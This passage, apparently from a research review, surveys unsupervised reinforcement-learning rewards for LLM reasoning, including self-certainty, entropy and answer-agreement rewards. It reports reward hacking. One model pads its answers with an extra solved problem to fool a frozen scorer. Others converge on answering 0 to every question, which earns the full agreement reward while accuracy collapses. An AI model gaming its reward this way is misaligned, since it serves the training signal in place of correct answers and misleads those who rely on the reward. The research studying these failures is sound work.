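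Intuitor still worked well in the original experiments. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on MATH problems without their answers, improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on a MATH test, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with checked answers. On a programming test it scored 15.3%, while the GRPO model scored 8.5%. But when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the reward, the model being trained learned to exploit it after about 100 updates by adding an extra, already solved problem to its response. This increased the certainty score while accuracy collapsed. Updating the scoring model along with the trained model prevented this in Zhao and colleagues' runs.

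Later work found that an up-to-date score is not always enough. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Some runs collapsed, with extremely large updates and a sudden drop in response length. A model specialised in mathematics, however, kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the early gain to better instruction-following, such as giving answers in the required format, rather than to better reasoning.

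Other methods reward agreement. The model answers a problem several times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. A model that always gives the same answer therefore earns the maximum reward, whether or not the answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on confidence or agreement all strengthen the model's initial preferences. If the model starts out giving one answer 60% of the time, training tends to raise that share toward 100%, even if the answer is wrong.

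*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 updates, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Every response in the group had the same final answer, so each earned the full reward.

These failures are stronger evidence of a changed optimum than the low Atari scores. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward for agreement suddenly rose as test accuracy collapsed, so the model was getting better at maximising its training reward. However, the experiment is weak evidence about bonuses added to a checked reward, because it had no task reward that would have fallen with accuracy.

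The damage differs between methods. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that when rewarding agreement on mathematics caused a collapse, it had little effect on other tasks, probably because it mainly corrupted the final answer. Rewards for confidence concentrated probability on a few tokens, which also affected the rest of the text.

He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method they tested, and that the timing depended more on the original model than on the training settings. Accuracy did not collapse when they trained on small sets of problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that a shift towards one answer spreads between problems during training. Removing this shared shift prevented collapse in one setting, but a neural network then collapsed in a different way.

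*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) rewards responses using a confidence-based vote and updates the model only on selected responses and groups. In tests with three base models, this training preserved more of the early gains. The model's own judgement still determines which answers are rewarded, so confident mistakes can still be rewarded.
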